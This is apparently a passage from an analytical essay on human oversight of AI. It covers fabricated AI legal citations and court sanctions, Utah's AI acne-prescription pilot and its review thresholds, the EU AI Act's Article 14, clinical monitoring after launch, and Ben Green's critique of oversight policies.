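The database covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. It doesn't count filings that someone checked and corrected in time, or false citations that nobody noticed, so it can't show how well the duty to check works.

Suppose people file 500,000 AI-assisted documents a year, 5% of the drafts contain an invented citation, and checking removes 95% of those. That leaves 1,250 bad filings, close to the 1,390 cases Charlotin has counted for 2026. There would also be 1,250 bad filings if only 0.25% of drafts contained an invented citation and nobody checked them. The count alone therefore cannot show whether a rule that requires checking prevents nearly all the errors or none.

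Charlotin doesn't think there are that many cases, "all things considered", but he also told NPR that he suspected there were many more than he had found. Both could be true, given how many documents courts receive. A court could get a much better estimate by drawing a random sample of filings and looking up every citation in them, including in cases where nobody complained.

Tests of legal research tools give some idea of what lawyers have to catch. In 2024, Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford asked leading tools more than 200 questions. These tools search legal documents before answering, which vendors had said would prevent invented cases. They still gave false or wrongly sourced answers 17% to 33% of the time, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*. In October 2025, the testing company Vals AI compared three legal tools and ChatGPT with lawyers on about 200 research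 questions. The AI products scored 74% to 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. Both tests predate today's models, and neither measures how often a finished brief contains an invented case.

Even a low error rate adds up over a whole brief. If a brief has 20 citations and 2% of citations are wrong, about a third of briefs contain at least one error. If 0.1% of citations are wrong, about 2% of briefs do.

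### Why penalties haven't stopped it

According to Hicks, most of the cases in the database involve people representing themselves. They have no licence to practise law, so a threat aimed at professionals does little to deter them. Many use AI because they can't get a lawyer, and they may not know where to look up a case.

For lawyers, the penalty may be too small or too unlikely to change what they do on a busy day. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a judge who fined a lawyer $1,000, sent him on a three-hour course and still granted part of his motion. Suppose a brief has 20 citations, and it takes ten minutes to confirm that each case supports the point. At $300 an hour, the check costs $1,000, as much as that fine. If the lawyer expects a 1% chance of getting caught with an error, checking pays only if getting caught would cost more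 than $100,000. Damage to a career could easily cost that much, so careful lawyers check. But a lawyer who puts the chance at 0.1% would need to fear a loss of $1 million. (This leaves out the client, who may lose the case because of bad research.)

Just confirming that the cases exist is much cheaper, at $100 if each citation takes one minute, and software can do most of it. The Free Law Project, where Hicks writes, offers free tools that check citations against court records, so it's hard to justify skipping this step.

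A real case can still be cited for something it doesn't say. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees, the defendants pointed out invented quotations in the other side's brief. The lawyer admitted using AI without verifying the citations and filed a correction the next day. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the correction removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. Lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation were caught citing fake cases and then filed a corrected brief that contained more of them, according to Masnick (2026). Both sets of lawyers already knew that a court was watching, so ignorance of the risk can't explain the second mistake.

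The check that worked in *Mata* and *Leiske* came from the opposing lawyers, who stood to gain from finding errors, whereas the person who signs a filing wants to finish it. Courts therefore already have the separation of roles that reviewers of coding agents often lack, but only when the other side has a lawyer with enough time to read the citations.

Charlotin credits the recent decline mostly to better models and tools. If he's right, improving the drafts has contributed more to the decline than punishing people who fail to check them. But penalties have continued over the same period, and we can't separate the two effects using the count alone.

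### Utah's first 500 acne patients

Utah's rule relaxes the required checks as the AI builds up a record. In October 2026 the state began a one-year pilot that allows an AI from Nolla Health to issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. According to Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards up to the 500th, and then checks a weekly sample.

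If the physician finds no errors in the first 100 cases, the rule of three puts the AI's error rate below about 3%. With none in 500, it's below 0.6%. This assumes the physician notices every error. If the physician catches only a share s of them, the limit becomes 3/(n × s):

| Cases without a reported error | Physician catches every error | Catches 70% | Catches 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 4.3% | 10% |
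| 500 | 0.6% | 0.9% | 2% |

The first stage is a weak test because an AI that gets 1% of prescriptions wrong has a 37% chance of getting through 100 cases without an error. Its chance of getting through 500 is less than 1%. It's a little odd that physicians stop approving prescriptions in advance after 100 cases, when there is still little evidence. The second stage provides most of the evidence, but in that stage an error reaches the patient before the physician sees it.

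The weekly sample can detect a large rise in the error rate. If the physician checks 20 cases a week and an update raises the error rate to 5%, each week's sample has a 64% chance of including at least one error. Detecting small changes takes much longer. A full year of checks adds only 1,040 cases, and supporting a claim of 99.9% accuracy takes 3,000.

The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that AI tools in its clinical pilots ordinarily have to reach a set rate of agreement with the clinicians checking them before they move to lighter monitoring. This is a strength, because poor results can stop a pilot from advancing. But agreement will look too high if physicians see the AI's choice first and go along with it, as doctors in experiments often do. Having physicians decide some cases without seeing the AI's choice would give a fairer figure.

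### Harms too rare for the pilot to find

A harm that affects one patient in 10,000 has about a 5% chance of occurring among the first 500 patients. Even if it does occur, reviewing the decision may not reveal it. A physician who looks at the record on the day of the decision can't see a skin reaction that starts two weeks later, and can't correct for a pregnancy the patient didn't mention. Finding these problems requires following up with enough patients for rare harms to appear.

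The short drug list limits such harms more than the sampling does. Nolla's AI may treat only mild acne and choose only from approved creams and gels. It can't prescribe isotretinoin, a pill for severe acne that can cause serious birth defects. Like restricted permissions for a coding agent, the list doesn't depend on anyone paying attention.

But the drug list limits only the damage the drugs can do. If the AI mistakes another skin disease for acne, the cream may do no harm, but the patient could lose months of proper treatment. The state tries to reduce that risk with rules on which patients qualify and when the AI must hand a case to a person. It also treats these handovers as correct behaviour and says companies should not gain from making fewer of them.

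An older Utah pilot shows why it matters which cases the physician reviews. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* describes Doctronic's AI as a service that renews existing prescriptions for chronic conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure. Originally, it could move to lighter checks after 250 prescriptions in total. If these had been split equally among ten groups of drugs, each group would have had 25, and the error rate in a group could be as high as about 11% even if all 25 were correct. The state now requires 250 prescriptions in each group, which lowers that upper limit to 1.2%. After that, a physician checks about 10% at random, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

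Utah's Medical Licensing Board wanted the state to go further, and in April 2026 it strongly recommended suspending the Doctronic pilot. The state kept the pilot running but has since removed two drugs from its list, including flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug. The Office of AI Policy calls the exchange with the board "a feature of the arrangement rather than a problem with it". That description is generous, given that the board asked for the programme to be suspended, but the regulator publishes its agreements and is at least using what it learns to tighten them.

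### What Article 14 asks of an overseer

The EU AI Act covers far more systems than Utah's pilots, so its rule on human oversight is much more general. Article 14 applies to high-risk AI, which includes many systems used in hiring, education, policing and medical devices. The maker has to design the system so that the people overseeing it can, as far as is appropriate:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it isn't working properly
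- stay aware of automation bias, which the law mentions by name
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

Another article requires organisations that use these systems to give the job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Article 14 doesn't require anyone to check every output, or say how many errors the overseer must catch. The physicians in the heart-sound experiment could reject any answer, but most didn't notice that the AI had got worse. A hospital could give its doctors a clear manual, a warning about automation bias and an override button, and they could still miss most of the errors.

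The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Suppose a system reports 1,000 matches, of which 100 are wrong, and each checker wrongly confirms 20% of the false matches. One checker would let through 20 false matches, while two would let through four if their mistakes were independent. Requiring two confirmations also means losing more true matches. If each checker wrongly rejects 5% of the 900 true matches, the number lost rises from 45 to about 88. That is a reasonable trade when a false match can lead to an arrest.

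The independence of the two checks is doubtful, however, because both people look at the same blurry picture of someone the system selected for looking like the suspect. The law also allows exceptions in policing, border control, migration and asylum, where a false match can do the most harm, if EU or national law considers the two-person check disproportionate.

The oversight duties are not yet binding. They were due to apply from August 2026, but amendments that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring and biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Regulators could use the delay to specify what evidence of effective oversight they will accept.

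### Oversight after launch

Clinical AI shows what may happen when a rule leaves the details to the user. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a 2026 review of 12 studies of AI in use. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the system after launch. The researchers propose a six-point checklist covering design through maintenance.

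Some of the 12 projects may have had formal oversight even though none reported it, since a paper about a new tool may include little about the committee that oversees it. Twelve is also a small number, so even if the projects were a random sample and reported everything, up to 22% of such projects could have formal oversight.

A broader survey gives a less bleak picture. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a national sample in which 58.1% of US hospitals did some monitoring after introducing AI in 2024, although most of those didn't check continuously for changes in performance. The two findings are compatible, because a hospital's data team can track accuracy without asking doctors what they see. Both jobs matter because statistics can show that accuracy has dropped, while a doctor may be the first to notice that the AI fails on patients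 with a certain implant.

According to Duke Health's *Comment*, a group from Duke and Erasmus MC sets out four conditions for oversight by clinicians to work: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical way to intervene. The EU's rules cover most of these but don't mention time, except perhaps as part of "support". Time may be the hardest to provide. According to BMJ Future Health (2026), regulators are relying on clinicians who are already at the limits of their time and attention.

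### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks rules like these can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that they make flawed systems look acceptable without making them safe.

He first argues that people can't do the job these policies give them. They accept wrong advice, override good advice, and can add biases of their own. Experiments on reviewers support much of this, but the claim is too broad if it means that people never help, since the radiologists in the German screening study and the postal keyers clearly helped. People do badly mainly when they have to approve a long series of outputs that are nearly all correct, and a rule could give them a better job than that.

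Green then argues that requiring oversight gives false reassurance. A government agency can answer every complaint about an algorithm by saying that a person makes the final decision, so it never has to show that the algorithm is good enough. A June 2026 viewpoint in *The Lancet* makes a similar argument about medicine. Its summary, quoted in HIFA's *The Lancet* (2026), says that human oversight works more as "symbolic reassurance than substantive protection".

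This part is harder to test, because nobody can observe what the agency would have done without the rule. It might have dropped the algorithm, which would support Green's argument, or it might have used it with no check. Utah's acne pilot gives some support to both sides. Physician review probably helped make the pilot acceptable, but the review also produces evidence that could end the pilot.

Finally, if a person signs off on the output, that person is blamed when it goes wrong, while the agency that bought the system and the company that built it avoid blame. This is a serious problem for a benefits officer who has two minutes per case and didn't choose the software. It's much less serious for a lawyer who chose to use ChatGPT and could have looked up the cases. Utah puts a physician's name on every prescription, but the company must also carry insurance or cover claims itself, and it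 can't broadly disclaim liability for harm to patients.

Human review also has a purpose that has little to do with error rates. Someone refused a benefit may want to explain their situation to a person who can listen and change the decision. Even a reviewer who catches few errors alone might correct one that the applicant points out, much as judges learn about invented cases from the opposing lawyers. Green's argument is weaker against this kind of review if the reviewer has the time and authority to change the result.

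Green would require an agency to show that using an algorithm is appropriate, and that its planned oversight works in tests, before the public or its representatives approve it. He doesn't want the algorithms to run without people. His requirement seems fair, and planting errors is a practical way to run the tests. If a reviewer catches 14 of 100 planted errors, the agency knows that the reviewer's signature provides little protection. Small agencies may lack the staff to run such tests, but the algorithm's maker could test the oversight once for many of them.
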